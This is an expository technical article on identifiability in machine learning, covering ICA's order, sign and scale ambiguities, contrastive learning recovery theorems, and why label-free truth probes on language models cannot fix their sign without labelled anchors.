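# Identifiability up to equivalence classes and the sign ambiguity of truth probes

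## What it means to identify something up to an equivalence class

In statistics, a quantity in a model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, and unidentifiable if two or more values would account for all of that data equally well. The problem is larger in machine learning, where a neural network that learns an internal description of images or text can usually reach its best score with many different descriptions. These may differ in the order of their coordinates, in scale, in sign or in more drastic ways. Researchers therefore usually prove only that a description is unique up to a known family of changes. The larger that family is, the less anyone can conclude from a single trained network. A small instance of the problem arises when researchers look inside a language model for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without labelled examples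 to show which side is which.

### Strict identifiability

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, which may be a single number or all the weights of a network. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution, because no amount of data can then favour one over the other. A model is strictly identifiable if this never happens for two different values, so that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, stress that identifiability is a property of the model and not of any estimation method. A better algorithm therefore cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

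Their example is a coin. If the model's only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it, so the model is identifiable. A computer program could replace the coin by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if z is above zero. Here z is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model assumes helped generate the data. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. Even infinitely many tosses would determine only the ratio, not μ or σ individually.

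Neural networks almost never pass the strict test. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) points out that swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing that function.

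### Equivalence classes, invariants and anchors

When exact identification fails, the usual approach is to require equivalence instead of equality. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable up to a relation ~ if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ ~ θ₂. The paper adds that the converse often holds too, in which case ~ relates exactly the parameters that the data cannot distinguish. Without the converse, ~ may also relate parameters that the data can distinguish, so it gives only an upper bound on the ambiguity.

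The relation has to be an equivalence relation, which Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) define in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* by the standard properties: everything is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Such a relation divides the set of parameters into non-overlapping subsets, called equivalence classes.

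The smallest neural network with a hidden layer multiplies an input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so the data follow y = b·a·x plus random noise. The distribution of y depends on the two weights only through their product. If the data show that ab = 6, the pair (2, 3) fits, and so do (1, 6), (12, ½) and (−2, −3). If two pairs count as equivalent whenever their products are equal, the equivalence class of (2, 3) consists of all pairs (2c, 3/c) for nonzero c. Multiplying one weight by c and dividing the other by c is the residual ambiguity, meaning the set of transformations that the objective and the data cannot rule out.

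The product of a and b is an invariant. It has the same value for every member of the class, so an analyst can read it off any fitted network. a and b also have the same sign in every member. Their individual values, their sum, and which of them is smaller are not invariant. A single fit might give the pair (2, 3), where a is smaller than b, but that order depends on where training began.

More data may shrink the class. If a second experiment shows that a² = 4, only (2, 3) and (−2, −3) remain, which differ only in overall sign. Further measurements of products and squares will never remove this ambiguity, since both pairs give the same values. An anchor, which is an outside fact that selects one member of the class (for instance, that a is positive), would remove it.

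A convention, unlike an anchor, selects one pair without providing any information about the sign. For example, an analyst might simply decide to write a as a positive number. Statisticians often handle ambiguity by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) gives an example from factor models, which explain many observed variables by a few latent ones through a matrix A. After normalizing the latent variables, an analyst who knows only the product of A with its transpose must still choose an orientation for A. The choice is harmless as long as nobody later treats it as meaningful.

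How useful an identifiability result is depends on how narrow the equivalence class is. If every parameter were equivalent to every other, any model would be "identifiable" and the result would be uninformative. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and gives independent component analysis, a method for unmixing signals, as a case where the class is narrow enough. The method leaves the order and scale of the recovered signals undetermined, but this hardly limits its practical use.

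### The usual ambiguities, from small to large

The equivalence relation nearly always comes from a family of transformations, with two solutions equivalent if some member of the family turns one into the other. For this to work, the family must contain the transformation that changes nothing, the reverse of every member, and the combined effect of any two members. Mathematicians call such a family a group, and its three requirements match the three properties of an equivalence relation. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) proves that transformations of the latent variables generate the equivalence classes of the parameters, so researchers can study a map on a few latent coordinates instead of one on many weights.

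The table shows the form of each common ambiguity for a representation with two coordinates, z = (z₁, z₂). Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

| Ambiguity | Form in two dimensions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | (±1 0; 0 ±1) | The absolute value of each coordinate |
| Permutation | (0 1; 1 0), or no change | The two values, without their order |
| Scaled permutation | (a 0; 0 b) or (0 a; b 0), a and b not zero | The pair of axes, as lines without a direction |
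| Rotation or reflection | (cos t −sin t; sin t cos t) or (cos t sin t; sin t −cos t) | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Invertible linear map | (a b; c d), with ad − bc not zero | Straight lines through the origin, parallels, dimension |
| Element-wise nonlinear map | (h₁(z₁), h₂(z₂)), each function continuous and invertible | Which coordinate is which, and the order of values along it, up to reversal |
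| Any invertible map | h(z₁, z₂) | Whether two points are the same point |

The families are listed roughly from mild to severe, but they are not all nested. Sign changes and permutations are separate families, and both belong to the scaled permutations as well as to the rotations and reflections. Those two families overlap, but neither contains the other. Doubling z₁ is a scaled permutation but not a rotation or reflection. A 45-degree rotation is not a scaled permutation because it mixes the coordinates. Both families are special cases of invertible linear maps. Cubing each coordinate is element-wise but not linear. The family in the last row contains all the others.

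Authors also combine these families of transformations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identifiability up to sign and permutation, up to permutation and an element-wise change, and up to an invertible linear map. Calling something "identifiable" is therefore of little use to readers unless the author names the family.

The larger the family of allowed maps, the fewer quantities an analyst may attribute to the representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains this for nested families. Maps that preserve distances also preserve angles. If the family also includes changes of overall scale, angles are still preserved but distances are not. If it grows to all invertible linear maps plus shifts, angles are no longer preserved either. This affects researchers who compare two directions in a network by the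 cosine of the angle between them, as they often do. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and have cosine 0, but the linear map (1 1; 0 1) keeps the first fixed and sends the second to (1, 1), so the cosine becomes about 0.71. When a result holds only up to a linear map, the cosine is therefore a property of one trained network and its coordinates.

Deep latent variable models, which are networks that generate data from hidden continuous variables, are an extreme case. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), without further restrictions their latent variables can be identified only up to any smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse. The distance between two latent points is therefore not invariant.

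### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

Sign ambiguity is among the mildest in the table and causes no problems in most applications. The relevant exception is using a language model's internal states to determine whether a statement is true.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. A single entry can carry many meanings at once, so researchers usually look for patterns across all entries. They also have to choose a layer and token position to study. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used the last token in the last layer unless otherwise stated, and sometimes got better results from the middle layers.

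A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation φ, adds a constant b, and either compares the result with a threshold or converts it to a probability σ(θ·φ + b), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

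A truth probe is meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Building one usually requires statements with known truth values. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes on 80 percent of such statements and tested them on the other 20 percent. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting the weights, did best, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The paper also tried a "mass-mean" probe, which takes the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. The labels fix this probe's sign because they show which average to subtract from the other.

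High accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found anything about truth, because true and false statements might differ in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this for the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. A classifier given only word sequences, trained on statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer, for a smaller and a larger Llama 2 model, so wording does not explain their result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a severe transfer failure, in which early-layer probes separate true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly but rank negated statements almost exactly backwards.

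Contrast pairs let researchers train a truth probe without truth values. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the answer given. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses the pair "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." A researcher can know that exactly one of the two is right without knowing which. The difference between ending in "Yes" and ending in "No" would otherwise dominate, so Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its group, either the "Yes" inputs or the "No" inputs, before they train the probe.

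Probes trained with labels are the better tool when sound labels are available. When Mueller and colleagues looked for known concepts such as tense and sentiment in two small language models, probes with labels clearly beat methods without them, except where two concepts almost always occurred together. Label-free probes are meant for questions that people cannot reliably answer, since a probe fitted to mistaken labels may learn to predict the mistakes. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters miss. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the problem may grow as models take on harder work, where human feedback becomes less reliable.

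There is some evidence that the approach can work. Burns and colleagues used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives the two members of each pair confident probabilities summing to one. Over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, against 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But to get the CCS figures, the researchers calculated accuracy under both possible readings of the probe for each test set and kept the higher number, which requires the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues likewise used the test labels to decide whether a positive score meant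 "true". They also built harder datasets, on which none of the methods they tried performed reliably.

### Three questions under one word

"Identifiable" covers three different claims about a network, and a proof of one is no proof of the others.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call a model statistically identifiable if any two solutions that minimize the expected loss give the same representation, up to a named family of transformations and, in their version, a small tolerance. They measured how closely two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, matched. When they allowed only reordering of coordinates, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space. It fell to 0.150 when they allowed rotation, reflection and a common change of scale, and to 0.131 when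 they allowed any linear map. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, language models of this type that make identical predictions have final representations related by a linear map.

Structural identifiability, as Nelson and colleagues use the term, concerns whether a model recovers the variables that generated the data. They trace the idea to the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl, who asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have produced the observed distribution. Claiming structural identifiability is stronger than claiming that separately fitted models will agree, because it presupposes that there is a true structure to find. For example, if the real relation between two quantities is a curve and every analyst fits a straight line by linear regression, then with enough data they will all arrive at the same line, but none will have recovered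 the curve.

The third question is whether a probe's objective picks out one direction inside a single fixed model. The activations are given, so the only unknowns are the probe's weights θ and constant b. The sign ambiguity of a truth probe falls under this question. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If the two probabilities in each contrast pair sum to one, as CCS encourages, the reversal swaps them and leaves the CCS objective unchanged. A theorem about how two language models relate to each other does not help determine the sign, and neither would complete knowledge of the process that generated the training text, unless someone used that knowledge to label an example.

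The change of sign also matters more here than in the other two settings. Nelson and colleagues remark that reflections "can usually also be ignored", which holds in their example, where it makes no difference whether a model records an object's position from left to right or from right to left. For a truth probe, the sign determines which answer is yes and which is no, so a probe that gets 84 percent of yes-or-no questions right under one sign gets 16 percent right under the other.

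## Order, scale and sign in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals without information about how they were mixed, and researchers can prove exactly what it leaves undetermined. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

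### The linear model

Let s = (s₁, s₂) be the two sources and x = (x₁, x₂) the two recordings, all shifted to have mean zero. The model is x = As, where the mixing matrix A contains the weights. Both A and s are unknown. The main assumption is that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other.

Hyvärinen and Oja use the mixing matrix (2 3; 2 1). If the sources at some instant are (1, 0.5), the first recording is 2·1 + 3·0.5 = 3.5 and the second is 2·1 + 1·0.5 = 2.5. Three other combinations of matrix and sources give the same recordings:

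| Change | Mixing matrix | Sources | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2 3; 2 1) | (1, 0.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| Swap the sources and the columns | (3 2; 1 2) | (0.5, 1) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| Double s₁ and halve the first column | (1 3; 1 1) | (2, 0.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| Negate s₂ and the second column | (2 −3; 2 −1) | (1, −0.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |

In general, let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the sources, and D a diagonal matrix with nonzero entries, which rescales or negates them. Then x = As = (AP⁻¹D⁻¹)(DPs), because the matrices in the middle cancel. The new sources DPs and the new mixing matrix AP⁻¹D⁻¹ give the same recordings as s and A at every instant, so a longer recording does not help distinguish them.

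The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix M, since x = (AM⁻¹)(Ms). Without the independence assumption, the sources would therefore be identifiable only up to an invertible linear map. The entries of DPs are still independent because each depends on a different one of the original sources, whereas most other choices of M make the entries of Ms dependent.

For example, suppose each source is uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it a variance of 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees and reflecting it gives y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent. When y₁ is at its maximum of about 2.45, both sources must equal √3, so y₂ must be 0. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can be anywhere from −2.45 to 2.45.

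### Why Gaussian sources also lose rotation

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, he showed that the mixing matrix can be found except for permutation and scaling, including changes of sign. His proof used a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian (normally distributed). According to Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, when there are no more sources than recordings, the mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. They derive a separate condition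 for when there are more sources than recordings.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities, and with two sources it reduces to one equation. Suppose that (s₁, s₂) and (y₁, y₂) are both independent pairs with unit variances and that both account for the recordings. One pair must then be a rotation of the other, possibly with a reflection, which only adds a change of sign. If the angle is t, then s₁ = cos t · y₁ + sin t · y₂ and s₂ = −sin t · y₁ + cos t · y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating it once with respect to each variable must therefore give zero. Writing the same density in terms of s₁ and s₂, with individual densities p₁ and p₂, turns this requirement into

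cos t · sin t · [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0.

If cos t or sin t is zero, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the sources and changes signs. Otherwise the two second derivatives must be equal for every combination of s₁ and s₂, so both must be the same constant. Only a Gaussian density has a logarithm whose second derivative is constant, so both sources would have to be Gaussian. This is why the theorem allows at most one Gaussian source.

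With two Gaussian sources of unit variance, the joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. In the example above, the recordings would have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. These three numbers fully describe a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, but A has four entries, so they don't determine A. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives the matrix (3.54 0.71; 2.12 −0.71), which produces the same three numbers. Classical factor analysis has this problem because it assumes Gaussian factors. Non-Gaussian data carry additional information in averages of higher powers, which ICA uses to rule out rotations.

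The linear model does not need full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that the model is identifiable under "pairwise mean independence", where the value of one source does not change the expected value of another, and that no weaker condition is enough. In the paper's simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

### Why the sign survives normalization

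Multiplying a source by c multiplies its variance by c². If every source must have unit variance, then c² = 1, which reduces the infinitely many possible values of c to two, 1 and −1. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs and n! orders, so there are 8 equally good solutions for two sources and 384 for four. The true variances remain unidentifiable, so we still cannot tell how loud each speaker was. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore call the normalization "a mere convention".

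The sign ambiguity also appears in the algorithms. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one way to find a source is to look for the weighted sum of recordings that is least Gaussian. A common measure is kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and unit variance is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian variable, −1.2 for each of the uniform sources above and −0.6 for an equal mixture of the two. Its absolute value is therefore larger for a single source than for the mixture, and an algorithm can look for a source by maximizing it. But a number and its negative have the same fourth power, so the objective has two equally high maxima for each source, at sᵢ and −sᵢ. The algorithm's starting point determines which one it finds.

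The recovered signals in Hyvärinen and Oja's illustration had reversed signs, which they say "has no significance". This is reasonable for speech, since a recording sounds the same when its waveform is turned upside down. Nelson and colleagues apply ICA to the representations of trained networks, and they also cannot determine the order or signs of the components.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing can be nonlinear, the model becomes x = f(s), where f is a smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that assuming independence then always leaves infinitely many solutions unless the analyst limits the possible mixing functions.

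The construction, which goes back to Darmois in 1952, works for any two observed variables. Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, and let z be the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less than this person. Among people of any given height, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and z together determine weight, so the pair (height, z) meets every requirement for a pair of independent sources. But an analyst could also have started with weight and computed the fraction of people of the same weight who are shorter than each person. The same procedure works starting from any smooth function of height and weight that can be paired with a second function to form an invertible map, so almost anything can count as an "independent component".

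Non-Gaussianity does not help when the mixing can be nonlinear, because an element-wise function can give each component any continuous distribution. Zhang and Chan (2008) start with two independent uniform sources and stretch each one until it is Gaussian. They rotate the pair by any angle, which leaves the two variables independent, and then compress each coordinate until it is uniform again. The resulting variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the original sources, but each is a mixture of both. Every angle gives one such solution.

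Restricting f can remove the ambiguity, but a strict enough restriction may rule out most nonlinear functions. For instance, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of f must be orthogonal at every point, f can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

Using additional observations is a more flexible solution. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that each data point comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a measurement or the class of an image. The distribution of each source changes with u, but the sources are independent given u. A false solution must then use the same function to produce independent components at every value of u, which is much harder than doing so at only one value.

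For example, suppose two Gaussian sources are mixed linearly. Both have variance 1 in the morning, but in the afternoon the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The morning data alone are consistent with any rotation. In the afternoon, however, the two components produced by the 45-degree mixture from before have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent. Knowing which data came from which part of the day therefore rules out this rotation.

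For general nonlinear mixing, u must affect the sources in sufficiently varied ways. With n sources, the theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner requires 2n + 1 suitable values of u, so two sources need five. Comparing one of these values with each of the others gives 2n lists of changes in the slopes and curvatures of the sources' log densities, and no list may be a weighted sum of the others. They acknowledge that this is not a weak assumption. If it holds, a network that learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with shuffled u recovers the sources up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. The guarantee requires unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot use it to work out how many samples they need.

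An element-wise transformation can still reverse a source, and sometimes even more information is lost. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models with changing variances, only the squares of the sources can be recovered, so 3 and −3 become indistinguishable. With an ordinary sign ambiguity, the two values remain distinct, but we can't tell which is which.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use observed classes as the auxiliary information. In their example, images of sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", while "predator" belongs only to sharks and "shell" only to turtles. They prove that, with enough diversity across classes, the hidden concepts that depend on class are identifiable up to order and an element-wise transformation. The coordinate for "shell" could therefore be high for animals with shells or for animals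 without them. An analyst can determine which by checking its values for turtles, but must already know that turtles have shells.

### Fixing a reflection by convention or by a known case

Factor analysts face the same choice whenever they report a result. Suppose a factor has weights of 0.8 on an arithmetic test, 0.7 on a vocabulary test and −0.5 on the time taken to finish. The weights −0.8, −0.7 and 0.5 fit equally well if every person's score on the factor also changes sign. Software might make the weight with the largest magnitude positive, which is a convention. An analyst who makes the arithmetic weight positive so that higher factor scores go with better arithmetic performance is using an anchor. Here both rules happen to select the first set of weights.

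Ideal-point models, which political scientists use to place legislators on a line according to their votes, have the same symmetry. A simple version gives legislator i a position xᵢ and sets the probability of voting yes on bill j to σ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function, βⱼ measures how strongly the bill divides the two ends of the line and αⱼ shifts the overall level of support. With α = 0.5, the probability is about 0.82 both for x = 1 and β = 2 and for x = −1 and β = −2. Reversing the sign of every x and every β leaves all predicted votes unchanged, so no number of votes can determine which end is conservative. The usual remedy is to require that a legislator with well-known conservative views has a positive position, which fixes the direction for everyone else.

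A known connection to an observed variable can also fix the order, scale and sign of the sources in ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe LiNGAM, a method for finding causes and effects in which each observed variable has its own source of random disturbance. Suppose that x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂. Solving for the disturbances gives the matrix (1 0; −0.5 1), but ICA might return (1 −2; 3 0), with the rows swapped and rescaled. The correct matrix must have ones on its diagonal, because each disturbance enters its own variable with weight 1. The row (3, 0) must therefore come first, since placing it second would put a zero on the diagonal. Dividing it by 3 and the other row by −2 recovers the original matrix, including the signs, so a positive e₂ raises x₂. We can recover the order only because LiNGAM also assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop.

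A convention lets analysts compare separate runs and prevents them from averaging a solution with its mirror image, which would bring every estimate close to zero. Only an anchor can show which end of a scale is which, and only if the outside fact is correct. If the supposedly conservative legislator in fact votes with the liberals, every position on the line will be reversed. A moderate is also a risky choice, because a small estimation error can put someone near zero on the wrong side. Even a correct anchor cannot establish that the line measures ideology. If the votes mainly divide government from opposition, fixing one conservative on the right will only determine which of those two groups appears there.

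## Rotations and linear maps in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network, called an encoder, to recognize which items belong together. With images, researchers usually make two altered copies of the same photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The two copies form a positive pair, and copies of other photographs serve as negatives. The encoder converts each image into a vector, and training moves the vectors of a positive pair together and those of unrelated images apart. As in nonlinear ICA, the theoretical question is when these vectors recover the latent variables behind the images. The pairing has the same role as the auxiliary variable in nonlinear ICA, because it adds information that single images lack.

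### The InfoNCE loss and its symmetry

Most contrastive methods minimize the InfoNCE loss or a close relative. Let f(x) be the encoder's vector for an item x, normally scaled to length 1. For an anchor x, its positive x⁺ and M negatives x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻, the loss is the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

The dot is the inner product, and the positive temperature τ controls how much differences between inner products matter. The fraction is the probability of choosing the true partner from M + 1 options. The loss is therefore small when the anchor has a larger inner product with its partner than with the distractors.

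For example, suppose the anchor's vector is (1, 0), the positive's is (0.8, 0.6), the only negative's is (0, 1), and τ is 0.5. The anchor's inner products with the positive and the negative are 0.8 and 0, so the probability is e^1.6/(e^1.6 + 1), or about 0.83, and the loss is about 0.18. Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The inner products are still 0.8 and 0, so the loss is the same.

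Applying any rotation or reflection to the outputs of f leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because the loss depends on these vectors only through their inner products, and an orthogonal matrix Q satisfies (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b. So f and Qf have the same loss on any amount of data. Q can mix all the coordinates, reverse one of them, or reverse all of them at once.

The symmetry shows only that the ambiguity is at least this large. An encoder that mixes the latent variables nonlinearly might still reach the same loss, and we need assumptions about how the pairs arise to rule that out.

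### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) were the first to link contrastive learning to nonlinear ICA, in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They cut a time series into segments and train a network to identify each data point's segment. The network computes a feature vector h(x), and a linear classifier on top gives a score for each segment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score for segment k equals log p_k(x) − log p₁(x) plus a constant, where p_k is the density of the data in that segment.

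Suppose the data are a smooth, invertible mixture of n independent sources whose variances change from segment to segment. In the simplest case, the log density of source sᵢ in segment k is λᵢ(k)·q(sᵢ) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function such as −s²/2. The mixing distorts the density in the same way in every segment, so this distortion cancels in the difference log p_k − log p₁. What remains is a weighted sum of q(s₁), …, q(s_n), and it must equal the classifier's weighted sum of the features. If the sources' variances change independently enough across segments, it follows that

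q(s) = A·h(x) + d

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d. Training has then undone the nonlinear part of the mixing, and ordinary linear ICA can find A up to order, scale and sign.

The function q is typically something like a square, which discards the signs of the sources. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the signs can still be recovered if q depends only on the absolute value of s and always rises or always falls with it. Since the mixing is invertible, the points where sᵢ = 0 divide the space of observations into two halves, and an analyst can call one half positive and the other negative. Only the choice of which half to call positive is arbitrary, and this is the ordinary sign ambiguity. They note that dividing the space this way may be very difficult in practice.

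### The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a recovery result for InfoNCE. It assumes that each observation is x = g(z), where z is a latent vector on the unit sphere in N dimensions. The function g is unknown but injective, so different latent vectors always produce different observations.

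They also assume that the latent vectors are uniformly distributed on the sphere, and that the positive's latent vector z⁺ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on the anchor's latent vector z, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺). This distribution is a counterpart of the normal distribution for points on a sphere, and a larger κ makes z⁺ tend to be closer to z. With κ = 1, the density at z is e², or about 7.4, times the density at the opposite point.

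Let h(z) = f(g(z)), the encoder's output as a function of the true latent vector. By the theorem, if f is differentiable and minimizes the InfoNCE loss with unlimited negatives, then h(z) = rAz for an orthogonal matrix A and a constant r. The encoder therefore inverts g, whatever g is, up to a rotation or reflection and a common scale. The proof has three steps.

First, as the number of negatives M grows, the InfoNCE loss minus log M approaches, up to a constant, the average cross-entropy between the true distribution of z⁺ given z and a model distribution with density proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z⁺)/τ). This cross-entropy measures how poorly the model distribution predicts samples from the true one. The step relies on the latent vectors being uniformly distributed, which makes the sum over negatives an estimate of the integral that normalizes the model's density.

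Second, cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Equality is possible because the model's density has the same exponential form as the von Mises-Fisher density, because g is injective, and because the encoder is flexible enough to invert it. Zimmermann and colleagues let the encoder's outputs have length √(τκ), so both exponents equal κ when z⁺ = z. The normalizing constants must then agree, which leaves

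h(z)·h(z⁺) = τκ (z·z⁺)

for every pair of latent vectors. The encoder therefore preserves all inner products up to a constant factor.

Third, a map with this property must be linear. Zimmermann and colleagues differentiate the equation once with respect to each vector and find that the matrix of derivatives of h is the same everywhere and orthogonal up to scale. This is where they use differentiability, but the result also follows without calculus. If we divide h by √(τκ) and apply the rescaled h to the N coordinate directions e₁, …, e_N, we get perpendicular vectors of length 1, which form a new set of axes. The coordinate of the rescaled h(z) along the i-th new axis is h(z)·h(eᵢ) = z·eᵢ = zᵢ. Apart from this scaling, the encoder has therefore kept every coordinate and only changed the axes.

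Under these assumptions, the angle between two latent vectors is invariant, but the value of a single coordinate is not. If z₁ records the position of a lamp and z₂ the colour of an object, the first coordinate of the representation may be any mixture of the two. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, consider this mixing harmless because users usually train at least one linear layer on top of the encoder, which can absorb the rotation. The labels used to train that layer then fix the orientation.

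The theorem also implies that two encoders trained on the same kind of data are rotations or reflections of each other, up to scale. Roeder and colleagues' more general result does not assume true latent variables, but it relates such networks only by a linear map. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, compared pairs of image networks that they had trained independently with a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as positives. The linear agreement between the two networks improved during training as the vectors of each class contracted towards their average. They still included a noise term in their model of the relationship, since real networks never match exactly.

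### Experiments with matched and broken assumptions

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with N = 10. They passed the latent vectors through a random invertible network with three hidden layers and trained an encoder only on the outputs. They fitted a linear regression between the learned and true latent vectors and reported R², the share of variance it explained. With all assumptions satisfied, the contrastive encoder reached an R² of 99.4 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for an encoder trained on the true latent vectors and 67.0 percent for the raw observations.

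Breaking the assumptions about distributions made little difference in most cases. R² was 99.9 percent when the true κ was 10 but the loss used 1, and also when the positives followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. R² was 99.0 percent on the sphere when neither the latent vectors nor the positives followed the assumed distributions. It was at least 98.1 percent in an unbounded space when the positives followed the assumed distribution but the latent vectors were not uniform. R² fell sharply only when the latent vectors were more concentrated than the positives around an anchor, because positives and negatives then look alike.

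These scores are strong evidence for recovery up to a linear map but weaker evidence for recovery up to a rotation, because a regression would also undo any stretching or shearing.

### From rotations to signed permutations

Rotations remain undetectable because the von Mises-Fisher density depends only on the angle between two vectors, which doesn't change when both are rotated together. Zimmermann and colleagues show that a different distribution can rule out rotations. They let the latent vectors fill a convex region such as a box, and assume that the density of a positive falls exponentially with its distance from the anchor. The loss must use the same distance in place of the inner product. An optimal encoder then preserves this distance up to scale, so it is an affine map, a linear map plus a shift.

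Which affine maps remain depends on the distance. Euclidean distance allows rotations. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates, as for a Laplace distribution, a rotation can change the loss. For example, a 45-degree rotation moves the point (1, 0), at distance 1 from the origin, to (0.71, 0.71), at distance 1.41. For this distance, and for every other distance that sums the α-th powers of the absolute differences and takes the α-th root, with α at least 1 and not equal to 2, the coordinates can only be reordered and have their signs reversed, apart from shifts and a possible common scale. This remaining ambiguity is a signed permutation, as in linear ICA with sources of unit variance.

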